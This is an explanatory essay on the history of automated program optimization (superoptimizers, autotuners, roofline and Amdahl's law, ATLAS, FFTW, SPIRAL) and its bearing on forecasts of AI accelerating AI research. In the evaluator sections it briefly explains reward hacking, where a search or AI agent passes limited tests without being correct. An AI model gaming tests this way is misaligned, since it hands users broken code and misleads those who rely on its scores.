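# What the history of automated program optimization predicts about how far AI can speed up AI research

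## How computers search for faster programs, and why AI forecasters care

Automated program optimization is the use of computers to find faster versions of programs. A person supplies a working program, or a description of what it should compute. Software then generates alternatives, checks that each gives the right answer, times it and keeps the fastest. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, at first for short sequences of machine instructions and later for numerical libraries, compilers and the code that trains and runs AI models. In recent systems the alternatives often come from an AI agent, meaning a language model that works on a task in many steps, running code and reading the results.

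Program optimization suits AI unusually well because its goal, the same output in less time, is a verifiable performance objective, meaning that a machine can score it without a human judge. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best with such goals and has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Progress has lagged on work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found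 none of the designs useful.

If AI is best at work that a machine can score, how much of AI research is such work, and how much can that work yield? Program optimization provides evidence about the yield, because people have been searching for programs that improve this kind of score for forty years. The share of research that a machine can score is harder to estimate.

Forecasters care about both parts because AI that automates AI research could speed up its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts this less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. People extrapolate whichever trend is easiest to extend, a complaint that Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes about AI forecasting as a whole. The paper offers a partial remedy, a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, modelled on the US government's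 database of occupations. The tasks fall under deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running jobs, analyzing results and communicating them. Making programs faster belongs mostly to building and running, and nobody has a way to automatically score decisions about what to work on.

### Candidates, search and evaluator

Any automated optimizer needs a space of candidate programs, a method for searching that space, and an evaluator that checks correctness and measures time.

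Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the program cuts them into tiles and works through these one by one. Someone has to choose the tile's height and width, the order of the three nested loops, and how many loop steps to write out in full so that the processor spends less time on bookkeeping. With four options each for height and width, six loop orders, and four options for how many steps to write out, there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 384 possible programs. All of them compute the same product, up to rounding. If each takes a tenth of a second to time, a computer can time them all in under forty seconds and keep the fastest.

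A program that does this is called an autotuner. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) used autotuners in *Roofline* to get the best code for four numerical routines on four quite different machines.

Timing every possible program soon becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. Ten choices with eight options each give about a billion programs, and timing those at the same rate takes more than three years. So most systems test only a sample, which they generate by making random changes to the best program so far, combining several good ones, or asking a language model for edits. Using a language model also changes which programs the search can reach. A conventional autotuner picks settings from a list that a person wrote, while a language model can discard the loops and write a different algorithm.

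Most of the difficulty is in the evaluator. One example is KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark that asks models to write kernels (small routines in which a large program spends much of its time) for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. According to *Can LLMs Optimize GPU Performance?* by Janapa Reddi and Tschand, KernelBench covers 250 tasks and reports the percentage of generated kernels that are both correct and faster than a baseline by more than a chosen factor.

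But "correct" usually means "passed the tests", and tests cover only some inputs. If the tests use only small matrices, the search can select a program that fails on large ones. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and any search that can find real improvements can also find ways to do this.

Evaluators also differ enormously in how much time and compute they need. A kernel runs in a fraction of a second, but a change to pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, may show its benefit only at full scale. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that this is why pretraining is relatively hard for agents to improve, whereas trying variations on prompts and on the software around a model takes them little time or compute. Even a goal that is verifiable in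 principle can take too much time or compute to verify thousands of times.

### Speedup over what?

Program speedup is the old program's running time divided by the new program's running time for the same result, so interpreting it requires knowing which old program was used.

One of the largest speedups on AlgoTune, a benchmark of optimization tasks, is 142×, on a calculation of how well the points of a network connect. Cunningham and Shetty trace it to replacing plain Python, which is slow at arithmetic, with calls to BLAS, a standard set of linear algebra routines that specialists have tuned for decades. They compare this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, where two AI-contributed changes brought gains of about 1.2% and 0.9%. One of those changes also replaced Python loops with faster library calls.

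So the same kind of edit can speed up a program by a factor of a hundred or by about one percent, depending on the code it replaces. Suppose a routine takes 100 seconds in plain Python, 1 second with a good library, and 0.9 seconds after an agent has tuned it further. The final program is 111× faster than the Python and 1.11× faster than the library version. The second figure is the more useful one for forecasting AI research, since a laboratory that spends heavily on computing presumably doesn't run its main workloads in plain Python.

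Weak baselines are especially misleading on GPUs, where a naive kernel can be orders of magnitude slower than a well-tuned one, as Janapa Reddi and Tschand note. A large speedup over naive code may therefore show only that the baseline was poorly optimized.

### The hardware limit

A search can also run out of room. A chip can perform only so many arithmetic operations per second, and it can move only so many bytes per second between its processor and its main memory. Williams and colleagues put the two limits into one formula, the roofline:

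attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The first example is an AMD server with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes per second. A program that does one operation per byte is limited to 15 × 1 = 15 billion operations per second by how fast data can arrive, so it is memory bound. At two operations per byte, the memory could supply enough data for 30 billion operations per second, but the processor can only do 17.6 billion, so the program is compute bound.

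Suppose the one-operation kernel currently runs at 5 billion operations per second. Its headroom, the ratio of the best attainable speed to the current speed, is 3. No search can make the kernel 4 times faster while it still moves a byte for every operation.

Much of the room for speeding up a program can come from ordinary neglect. On the same server, code that made poor use of the processor's ability to do several operations at once, and that mixed additions and multiplications unevenly, could reach at most 2.2 billion operations per second, an eighth of the peak. Fixing both problems could raise that limit eightfold, but the gain could not be repeated.

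The formula still applies to current hardware, and profilers such as OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plot programs against it. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format and 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A program therefore needs roughly 295 operations per byte (989 divided by 3.35) before arithmetic becomes the constraint.

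When a language model writes text for a single user, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, its main matrix multiplications do about one operation per byte read from memory. The roofline limit is then about 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of the chip's peak. Serving a hundred users together raises this limit about a hundredfold, because the chip fetches the model's weights once and uses them for everyone.

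A chip's advertised peak speed can overstate how much faster a program could run. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes matrices with zeros in a particular pattern, and the peak for ordinary work is half as high. A kernel running at 800 trillion operations per second could therefore speed up by at most 1.24×, rather than the almost 2.5× implied by the advertised figure. Since H100s usually reach only 80–85% of the realistic peak, that kernel has little room left to improve.

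The roofline limits how fast a computation with given counts of operations and bytes can run, so a program that changes those counts can still run faster. For example, storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes to fetch. On Google's TPU v5e chip, arithmetic then becomes the constraint when 120 tokens share a fetch, instead of 240. The lower precision also changes the model's outputs slightly, so whether it gives "the same result" depends on how much error the evaluator tolerates.

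### Amdahl's law

Kernels are parts of larger programs, and speeding up a part helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967, in an argument about parallel processors, without writing down an equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form. If a part takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times faster, then

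overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 20% of the time in a training run and an agent makes it twice as fast, the whole run speeds up by 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11×. Doubling the kernel's speed again speeds up the run by only another 1.06×, because the kernel now takes 11% of the shorter run. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25× faster than at the start. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 90% of the time would speed up the run by 1.82×.

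Hill and Marty open with a remark by Thomas Puzak of IBM: "Everyone knows Amdahl's Law, but quickly forgets it." Announcements of kernel speedups often omit f, the fraction of the program's original runtime spent in the kernel. Without it, readers can't tell whether a 2× kernel speedup makes the whole program much faster.

### From faster programs to faster research

Research speedup is how many times faster AI research progresses with AI help than without it. This is different from program speedup, and making a kernel run twice as fast does not mean that research progresses twice as fast.

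Faster programs matter to AI forecasters because they could speed up AI research. A faster kernel reduces the computing time needed to train a model or serve it to users. This raises effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. A laboratory can then run more experiments, which should bring more research progress. Some of the gain can be lost at each step. For example, if half of a laboratory's computing goes to training runs that the kernel made 1.11× faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.05×, so the laboratory can run about 5% more experiments on the same chips.

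A timer can't measure how much progress those experiments bring. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes research as a process in which one failed step can hold up the rest, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort. This is Amdahl's law applied to people instead of processors. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but cautions that its supply of computing had grown a great deal too.

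An agent that doubled the speed of every routine a laboratory runs would double the laboratory's effective compute, which is worth a great deal of money. But if effective compute was already doubling every year, this one-time gain would put the laboratory a year ahead of its old path and keep it roughly a year ahead, whereas a lasting research speedup would make the lead grow. Agents can also help research in ways that a record of program speedups doesn't capture, such as fixing broken experiments.

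Research speedups also need a baseline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the one that the AI company Anthropic chose for its safety policy: progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a similar-looking figure, roughly twice the company's earlier pace. But that figure compares the company's pace with its past rather than with what it would be without AI, and other things changed too. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The twofold figure also drops to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence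 behind it comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to score automatically.

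## Superoptimizers: searching for the best possible instruction sequence

Superoptimizers provide the longest record of automated program optimization. A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the fastest or shortest instruction sequence that computes a given function. It generates complete alternative sequences and compares them. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, also try to make code fast, but they apply rules their developers wrote, mostly one small change at a time, and produce the best possible sequence only by chance.

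### Massalin's exhaustive search

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described the program that gave the field its name. The program took a short routine for the Motorola 68020 processor and generated every possible program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until it found one whose outputs matched the routine's. Because it tried shorter programs first, the first match was also the shortest.

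Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Most programmers would write it with comparisons and conditional jumps. The C compiler on a Sun workstation produced nine instructions, and Massalin estimated that clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

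The trick relies on the carry flag, a bit the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. The number x starts in register d0, and the answer ends in register d1.

1. `add d0,d0` doubles d0. Negative numbers have a 1 in their top bit, and doubling pushes that bit out into the carry flag. The flag is now 1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
2. `subx d1,d1` computes d1 − d1 − carry. Whatever d1 held before cancels out, so d1 is now −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
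3. `negx d0` computes 0 − d0 − carry. Only the side effect matters here: the subtraction has to borrow, which sets the carry flag to 1, unless x was zero.
4. `addx d1,d1` computes d1 + d1 + carry. For a negative x this is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For zero it is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and for a positive x it is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

Massalin's first version checked candidates by converting them into logical formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, enough to find programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on some inputs instead. For the sign function, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input. Surviving candidates had to pass on every number from −1024 to 1024. Almost every wrong program failed on the first or second input, so the superoptimizer could test 50,000 programs a second. It produced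 programs of 12 instructions in several hours, and Massalin checked the results by hand.

### The exponential wall

With k possible instructions, there are k^n programs of n instructions. Massalin reached programs of 12 instructions only by restricting the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, *Stochastic Superoptimization*, 2012). Even ten choices per step give a trillion programs of that length, and testing them all at 50,000 a second would take about 230 days. Massalin avoided most of this work by skipping any program with an obviously wasteful sequence, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X.

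The number of possible programs grows much faster with length when the instruction set is larger. *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (Bansal and Aiken, 2006) counted 5,453 possible instructions for x86, the processor family in most PCs, even with limits on the registers and constants an instruction could use. That makes 29 million programs of two instructions and 162 billion of three. Many of these differ from another only in register names, or contain an instruction that a more efficient one could replace. Removing them left 3.11 billion programs of three instructions, which one processor could get through in under two hours at the reported 500,000 a second.

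But going from two instructions to three multiplied the reduced count by about 2,600. At the same rate of growth, a search of all four-instruction programs would take one processor about half a year. A processor a thousand times faster therefore could not search all four-instruction programs in the time the original processor took to search all three-instruction programs.

*Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) describes a superoptimizer for several processors that limited the same growth. It allowed only five constants, because allowing every 32-bit constant would have meant more than four billion choices at each step, and it used only values that earlier instructions had computed. That still left between 100 and 1,000 choices per step. Most searches took a few seconds, but searches for five-instruction programs with three inputs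 could take a large part of an hour.

These restrictions also weaken the guarantee, since the result is only the shortest program among those the search covers. Massalin had published a seven-instruction program for multiplying by 625. Granlund and Kenner got it down to six by noticing that an instruction meant for computing memory addresses can also multiply by five. Four of these instructions multiply by 625, which is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, and two more copy the number in and out.

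Short sequences can still be useful if a compiler needs them often. Granlund and Kenner's program found a sequence of at most three instructions, without a jump, for each of the 16 basic comparisons on IBM's RS/6000 processor. After talking with some of the processor's architects, they had believed that no such sequence existed for many of these comparisons. The known way to avoid jumps took six or seven processor cycles, while the new sequences took at most three. Granlund and Kenner added them to GCC, the GNU project's C compiler, so its users benefited without running any search.

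Denali, which Joshi, Nelson and Randall presented in 2002, reduced the search by considering only programs it could reach from the original through rules that preserve the result, such as replacing a multiplication by four with a shift of two binary places. This made longer programs manageable. Schkufza and colleagues object that an expert has to write the rules, and that Denali can't find a trick the rules leave out.

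Bansal and Aiken kept the exhaustive search but ran it in advance. Their system collected short sequences from existing software, looked for faster replacements and stored these in a database. It handled sequences of up to six instructions and searched for replacements of up to three. Applying the finished database to a complete program took less than two seconds. Of the roughly 600 replacements the system used on a standard set of programs, eight accounted for about two thirds of all uses.

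### Why passing tests isn't enough

Massalin reported never finding an incorrect program among the results. GNU's superoptimizer page reports the same, but warns that a generated sequence might be wrong "with a very small probability" and that users should check it.

Bansal and Aiken, by contrast, added an exact check and found that a number of candidates that had passed all their tests were wrong. They had tested each candidate on 18 inputs: one with every bit set to 0, one with every bit set to 1, and 16 random ones.

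For example, suppose a routine checks whether y equals x + 1. The correct answer is no on the all-zeros input, because 0 is not 1, and also on the all-ones input, where both numbers are −1. For two random 32-bit numbers, the chance of a yes is about one in four billion. A program that always answers no would therefore almost certainly pass every test, and it is also very fast. This is a simple form of reward hacking. Memory causes a similar problem, because random tests almost never make two addresses refer to the same place.

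An exact check translates both programs into a logical formula that is true only for a starting state from which they produce different results. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for such a state. If it shows that none exists, the programs are equivalent on all inputs. If it finds one, the candidate is wrong. The superoptimizer can then add that state, say x = 0 and y = 1, to its tests, so that later candidates with the same mistake fail immediately.

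Such proofs are much slower than tests. Schkufza and colleagues could do well under 100 proofs a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs. Like Bansal and Aiken, they used tests to discard most candidates and ran proofs only on the rest. The solver got stuck on formulas with two or more 64-bit multiplications, so they simplified the formulas by treating multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs. With this simplification, the check can reject a correct program but can't accept a wrong one.

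### STOKE's random search

Schkufza and colleagues wanted longer programs than exhaustive search could reach, and were willing to give up the guarantee of finding the best one. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and decides after each change whether to keep it. It may replace an operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction. A cost function guides the search:

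cost = (difference from the correct output) + (estimated running time)

To compute the first term, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs by default and counts the wrong bits in its output. It adds penalties for errors such as reading from a forbidden address. STOKE calls the solver only when a candidate passes every test. The second term adds up the average time each instruction takes. Timing millions of candidates would be far too slow, so STOKE times only the finalists.

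STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by an amount Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is 0.1. The probability is 37% for a change that raises the cost by 10 and 0.7% for one that raises it by 50. Accepting some of these changes lets the search pass through slower or incorrect programs on its way to a better one.

Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to programs that are partly correct. A pass-or-fail score would rate a program with one wrong bit the same as random instructions, leaving nothing to guide the search. STOKE also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, with a small penalty. Schkufza and colleagues found that, on their main example, a search without this credit did only slightly better than random guessing in the time the full version took to find a correct program.

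That example is a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. GCC, at its highest optimization setting, built the product from four multiplications and then combined the pieces. The better version uses an x86 instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns the full 128-bit result. No series of small, correct improvements leads from the first version to the second. A search would have to build the new version next to the old one, scoring worse at each step, and delete the old one only at the end. The acceptance rule allows this in theory, but it would practically never happen.

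So STOKE splits the work into two phases. The first starts from random instructions, ignores speed and looks for any program that gives the right answer. Because it doesn't start from the compiler's code, it can arrive at a different algorithm. The second phase makes these programs and the original faster. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

For the OpenSSL routine, STOKE produced 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's version and slightly faster than the experts' handwritten code in OpenSSL. The baseline here is much stronger than in many claims about program speedups. On other routines, STOKE often only matched the production compilers.

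STOKE did badly where partial credit was misleading. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer always contains a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by just one bit per test. It scores as nearly correct but contains nothing useful to build on. The first phase failed on three of the 25 short bit-manipulation benchmarks, including this one, although the second phase still improved the original code. STOKE also couldn't optimize across the iterations of a loop. On a loop that doubles every number in a list, its code was slower than GCC's, which avoided reloading the same pointer from memory on each iteration.

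STOKE picked its changes at random, with fixed probabilities. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) describes a version that learned from a set of training programs which changes were worth proposing. The search was still random, but the proposed changes were better. This was a step towards the language models that now propose whole edits.

### Souper: solvers inside a compiler

A solver can also help find candidates. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) is a superoptimizer for LLVM, the framework behind the C and C++ compiler Clang. It works on LLVM's intermediate code, before the compiler turns it into instructions for a particular processor. It handles integer calculations but not floating-point arithmetic or reads from memory.

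Souper first uses the solver to connect a few available operations into a program that gives the right answer for one input. The solver then checks whether this program is right for all inputs. If it isn't, Souper rules it out and tries again. Souper starts with replacements that need no new instructions, such as a constant, and then allows one new instruction, then two.

Sasnauskas and colleagues give the example of a function that adds 3 to a number a if its remainder after division by four is 0, adds 2 if the remainder is 1, and adds 1 if it is 2. The function then returns the last two bits of the result. Souper can prove that these bits always form the number 3, so the calculation reduces to "return 3".

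When Souper compiled LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang program was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain the slowdown. Each change was local and provably correct, and only replaced a variable with a constant, which should not slow anything down.

Compiling a program with Souper for the first time often took 5 to 25 times as long as with LLVM alone. Souper stores what it finds, so compiling LLVM again took about nine minutes, compared with eight without Souper. A later version of Souper lists up to several hundred candidates for some patterns and has the solver check each one. Verification remained slow enough that *PrediPrune* (2025) uses machine learning to discard candidates before they reach the solver.

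Souper probably helped most people indirectly. Developers of LLVM and of Microsoft's C++ compiler looked at its suggestions and implemented some by hand, much as Granlund and Kenner had done for GCC 25 years earlier.

### AlphaDev and sorting

Google DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to the same problem in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023). Its system, AlphaDev, treats writing a program as a single-player game. Each move adds one instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program gives correct results and how short or fast it is. AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network suggests promising instructions and predicts how well the program will turn out, and a tree search uses both to choose the next move.

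They chose routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Software calls these constantly, because sorting a long list often involves dividing it into short pieces. The best human versions were sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons and swaps without jumps. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18 and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the human record of 28.

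At one point, the standard three-number routine computes the minimum of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing the minimum of A and B gives the same result with one fewer instruction.

Correctness is much easier to check here than for most programs, because a program that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way for 1, 2, 3 as for 10, 20, 30. Three numbers can be in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every case.

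Instruction count was a poor guide to speed for routines that had to accept inputs of different lengths. When AlphaDev optimized for length, it cut the routine for sorting up to five numbers from 115 instructions to 63. When it optimized for measured time, its routines for sorting up to three, four and five numbers were between 1.04 and 1.06 times as fast as the human benchmarks. The same method made a routine for decoding integers about three times as fast. The sorting gains were probably smaller because people have been tuning sorting routines for decades, which left less room for improvement.

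LLVM's standard C++ library, which has several million users, adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. The library's sorting became much faster for the shortest lists but less than 2% faster for very long ones. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since sorting the smallest pieces of a long list is only a small part of sorting the whole list.

### From fragments to whole programs

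Bansal and Aiken measured both fragments and complete programs, so their results show the same drop most clearly. On six small kernels that process arrays, their system produced code 1.7 to 10 times as fast as GCC's. Some of the largest gains came from instructions that process several numbers at once, which the version of GCC they compared against didn't appear to use. On complete programs, including a file compressor and a chess program, the gain over GCC was 1–5%. The gain over Intel's compiler, which was better tuned to the processor, was less than 1%.

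Amdahl's law gives an estimate of how little of the running time such improvements affect. If the replaced fragments became 1.7 times as fast and the whole program became 1.05 times as fast, those fragments took about 12% of the original running time. If the fragments became ten times as fast and the program's overall speedup was the same, they took about 5%.

The pattern also appears beyond machine instructions. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "superoptimization" for the work of AI agents that speed up entire codebases. In one of its examples, human developers changed Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, so that creating certain objects that represent angles and coordinates became 2–5 times as fast. The coordinate transformations that use these objects improved by only about 15%.

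Superoptimizers never became a standard part of compilers because they sped up whole programs so little. Programmers won't wait several times as long for code to compile in exchange for a 1% speedup. As *Compilers Should Have a Superoptimize Flag* (2025) puts it, the speedups "rarely justified the added complexity", and hardware was getting faster every year anyway.

The essay argues that AI has changed this calculation. A laboratory may compile a GPU kernel once and run it for an enormous number of hours, so an extra hour of compilation is negligible by comparison. The kernels are also easier to search than ordinary software because their structure is more regular. The essay cites Twill, a system that can guarantee in a few minutes that it has applied certain optimizations to several important kernels in the best possible way. Such a guarantee is useful even when the speedup is tiny, because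 engineers then know they can stop looking for improvements of that kind. Other superoptimizers now search over whole neural-network programs.

The economic argument seems right to me only as an argument about cost.

 

If a kernel runs for a million GPU-hours, making it 1% faster saves about 10,000 GPU-hours. That is a hundred times the compute used by a search that takes 100 GPU-hours. For a program that runs for one hour in total, the same improvement saves 36 seconds. But even if a laboratory ran nothing except the million-hour kernel, the improvement would let it run only 1% more experiments on the same chips.

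## Self-tuning numerical libraries: ATLAS, FFTW and SPIRAL

Superoptimizers worked on short instruction sequences, which usually took up little of a program's running time. In the 1990s, several research groups worked instead on a few routines, such as matrix multiplication, where many scientific programs spend most of their time. They built libraries that tune these routines to the machine they run on.

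### Why experts kept retuning the same routines

Scientific programs usually leave matrix and vector operations to the BLAS, whose routines have the same names and inputs on every machine. A processor maker can write its own fast version, and every program that calls the BLAS then speeds up without any changes. In *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000) estimated that writing such a version took highly trained people many months. These specialists also had to repeat the work for each machine, because a change that speeds up a routine on one processor can slow it down on another.

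According to Netlib, an online repository of numerical software, hardware doubled in speed every eighteen months, but tuning software for a new processor often took more than a year. At that rate, by the time a processor had a tuned library, the newest processors were already about 1.6 times as fast.

Compilers couldn't replace experts who optimized code by hand. As late as 2012, *Reliable Generation of High-Performance* reported that code from optimizing compilers often ran at only a quarter of the speed of hand-optimized code.

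Tuning can help more when a routine reuses each number more often. Adding two vectors uses each number once, so memory bandwidth limits the speed, and Whaley and colleagues estimated typical gains of 0–15%. For multiplying a matrix by a vector, they estimated 10–300%. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and uses each input number n times. A naive program may fetch the same number from main memory repeatedly, so a tuned version can be orders of magnitude faster.

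### PHiPAC and ATLAS

PHiPAC, from Berkeley, was the forerunner for matrix multiplication. In *Optimizing Matrix Multiply using PHiPAC*, Bilmes, Asanović and colleagues (1997) presented guidelines for writing fast C code, a generator that produced many variants that followed them, and scripts that timed the variants and kept the fastest. They found that writing the generator and scripts took less effort than tuning one version by hand for one machine.

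ATLAS, from the University of Tennessee, turned the idea into a full BLAS library, which Yelick, Vuduc and Demmel, in *Code Synthesis for Automatic Tuning*, list as adopted by the mathematics package MATLAB. When a user installs ATLAS, it goes through these steps:

1. It measures the machine. To find the size of the L1 cache, the small, fast memory closest to the processor, it makes a fixed number of memory accesses over smaller and smaller areas and looks for the biggest jump in speed. It also estimates how many registers the processor has for decimal numbers, and checks whether one instruction can both multiply and add.
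2. It chooses a block size. ATLAS cuts the matrices into square blocks and times multiplications of blocks of different sizes. A 32 KB cache holds 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes each, or one block of 64 × 64. ATLAS would try widths of 16, 20, 24 and so on up to 64, which makes 13 candidates. It never tries a width above 80.
3. It chooses a smaller tile to keep in registers. With a 4 × 4 tile of the result, the program loads four numbers from each input matrix and does 16 multiply-adds with them. That is half a load per multiply-add, compared with two loads if it computes one result at a time. The tile needs 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 registers.
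4. It chooses how many steps of the innermost loop to write out in full, which is called unrolling. The unrolled code must still fit in the cache for instructions.
5. It chooses how far apart to place each multiplication and the addition that depends on it, so that the processor has other work while it waits for the product. It then tunes the order of the loads in a similar way.
6. It builds the library with the fastest settings.

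ATLAS mostly tunes one setting at a time and holds the others at reasonable values. With five settings of ten options each, this would take 50 timings instead of the 100,000 needed to test every combination. The search can miss settings that work well only in combination, so ATLAS revisits some earlier choices at the end. In 2000, a typical installation took one to two hours for each number format.

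Experts can also contribute handwritten routines. ATLAS times these too, and uses one if it beats the generated code.

### FFTW's planner

FFTW computes Fourier transforms, which separate a signal into its frequencies. Computing a transform of n points directly from the definition takes about n² operations, but a fast Fourier transform takes about n log n because it splits a large transform into smaller ones and combines the results. A large transform can be split in many ways, and the best way depends on the machine.

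Frigo and Johnson, in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3*, describe how the program chooses:

1. The user gives the planner the size of the transform and the layout of the data in memory.
2. The planner splits the problem into smaller transforms, and splits those again, until it reaches sizes that it can solve directly with short pieces of code called codelets. FFTW comes with about 150 of these, which a special compiler generated from mathematical descriptions.
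3. It times different plans on the actual machine and keeps the fastest.
4. The user runs that plan as often as needed.

A transform of 1,024 points has 512 possible series of factors, since 1,024 is the product of ten 2s. To avoid timing them all, the planner assumes that the fastest plan for a small transform is also the fastest when that transform is part of a larger one. It then finds the best plan for 2 points, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 1,024, reusing the earlier results, which takes at most 55 timings. The assumption is sometimes wrong, because a small transform can run at a different speed when its data are scattered across memory.

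Planning can still take a long time. This matters little to someone who runs thousands of transforms of the same size, and for everyone else FFTW can quickly return a reasonable plan.

Older Fourier transform programs were designed to minimize the number of arithmetic operations. Frigo and Johnson found that this no longer gave the fastest code on modern processors. AlphaDev's developers later found, similarly, that code with fewer instructions was not always faster.

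### SPIRAL's formulas

SPIRAL searches over formulas. It writes a transform as a product of simpler steps and uses mathematical rules to replace one formula with another that gives the same result. For a transform of four points, one rule gives

DFT₄ = (DFT₂ ⊗ I₂) · T · (I₂ ⊗ DFT₂) · L

The steps run from right to left. L reorders the inputs x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ as x₀, x₂, x₁, x₃. I₂ ⊗ DFT₂ applies a two-point transform, which is a sum and a difference, to each neighbouring pair. T multiplies the last value by −i, where i is the square root of −1. DFT₂ ⊗ I₂ then applies the two-point transform to values two places apart. This takes eight additions and subtractions, compared with twelve when computing the transform directly from its definition.

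For larger transforms, SPIRAL can produce many formulas by applying such rules repeatedly and in different orders. It translates candidate formulas into code, times the code and uses the results to choose what to try next. The formula also shows which parts suit a processor that can add several pairs of numbers at once. For example, the last step above adds the first two values to the last two, which such a processor can do in one instruction.

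FFTW searches when the user's program runs and combines codelets that work on any machine, while SPIRAL searches beforehand and produces code for a particular machine. According to Frigo and Johnson, SPIRAL's developers tried a wider range of search methods, including machine learning.

Each of these systems contains a great deal of knowledge about one kind of calculation. OpenTuner, which researchers at MIT released in 2014, provides only the search. A user lists the settings and supplies a way to score each combination. OpenTuner runs several search methods at once and gives more trials to those that have recently found improvements. It can tune compiler options as easily as matrix routines, but the user still has to decide which settings it can change.

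### How fast the tuned libraries were

PHiPAC's matrix multiplication reached around 90% of the hardware's peak speed on five workstations and over 80% on a sixth. The ATLAS project lists timings for eleven later systems, ranging from 60% of peak on a Transmeta Efficeon to 90% on an Intel Itanium 2. Further optimization could therefore have sped up the code by at most a factor of 1.67 on the Efficeon and 1.11 on the Itanium 2.

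ATLAS was often about as fast as the processor makers' own libraries. Whaley and colleagues describe near parity in matrix multiplication as typical and a Sun processor as the worst case. ATLAS did better on some less popular routines, because the makers had put much more effort into some parts of the BLAS than others.

Frigo and Johnson compared FFTW with more than 50 other programs and found it generally faster than other public code and comparable to hardware makers' own libraries. Bernstein, who wrote the competing library djbfft, disputed an earlier round of these benchmarks, saying that the FFTW developers had tested an outdated version of djbfft and slowed it by changing its compiler options.

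### Was the search necessary?

Yotov, Li and colleagues, in *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, replaced ATLAS's search with formulas and kept its code generator, so any difference in speed had to come from the settings. In one of their simpler formulas, for example, the cache has to hold one block, one column of a second block and a single result:

N² + N + 1 ≤ cache size

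With room for 4,096 numbers, the largest N is 63. Rounding down to a multiple of the 4 × 4 register tile gives 60.

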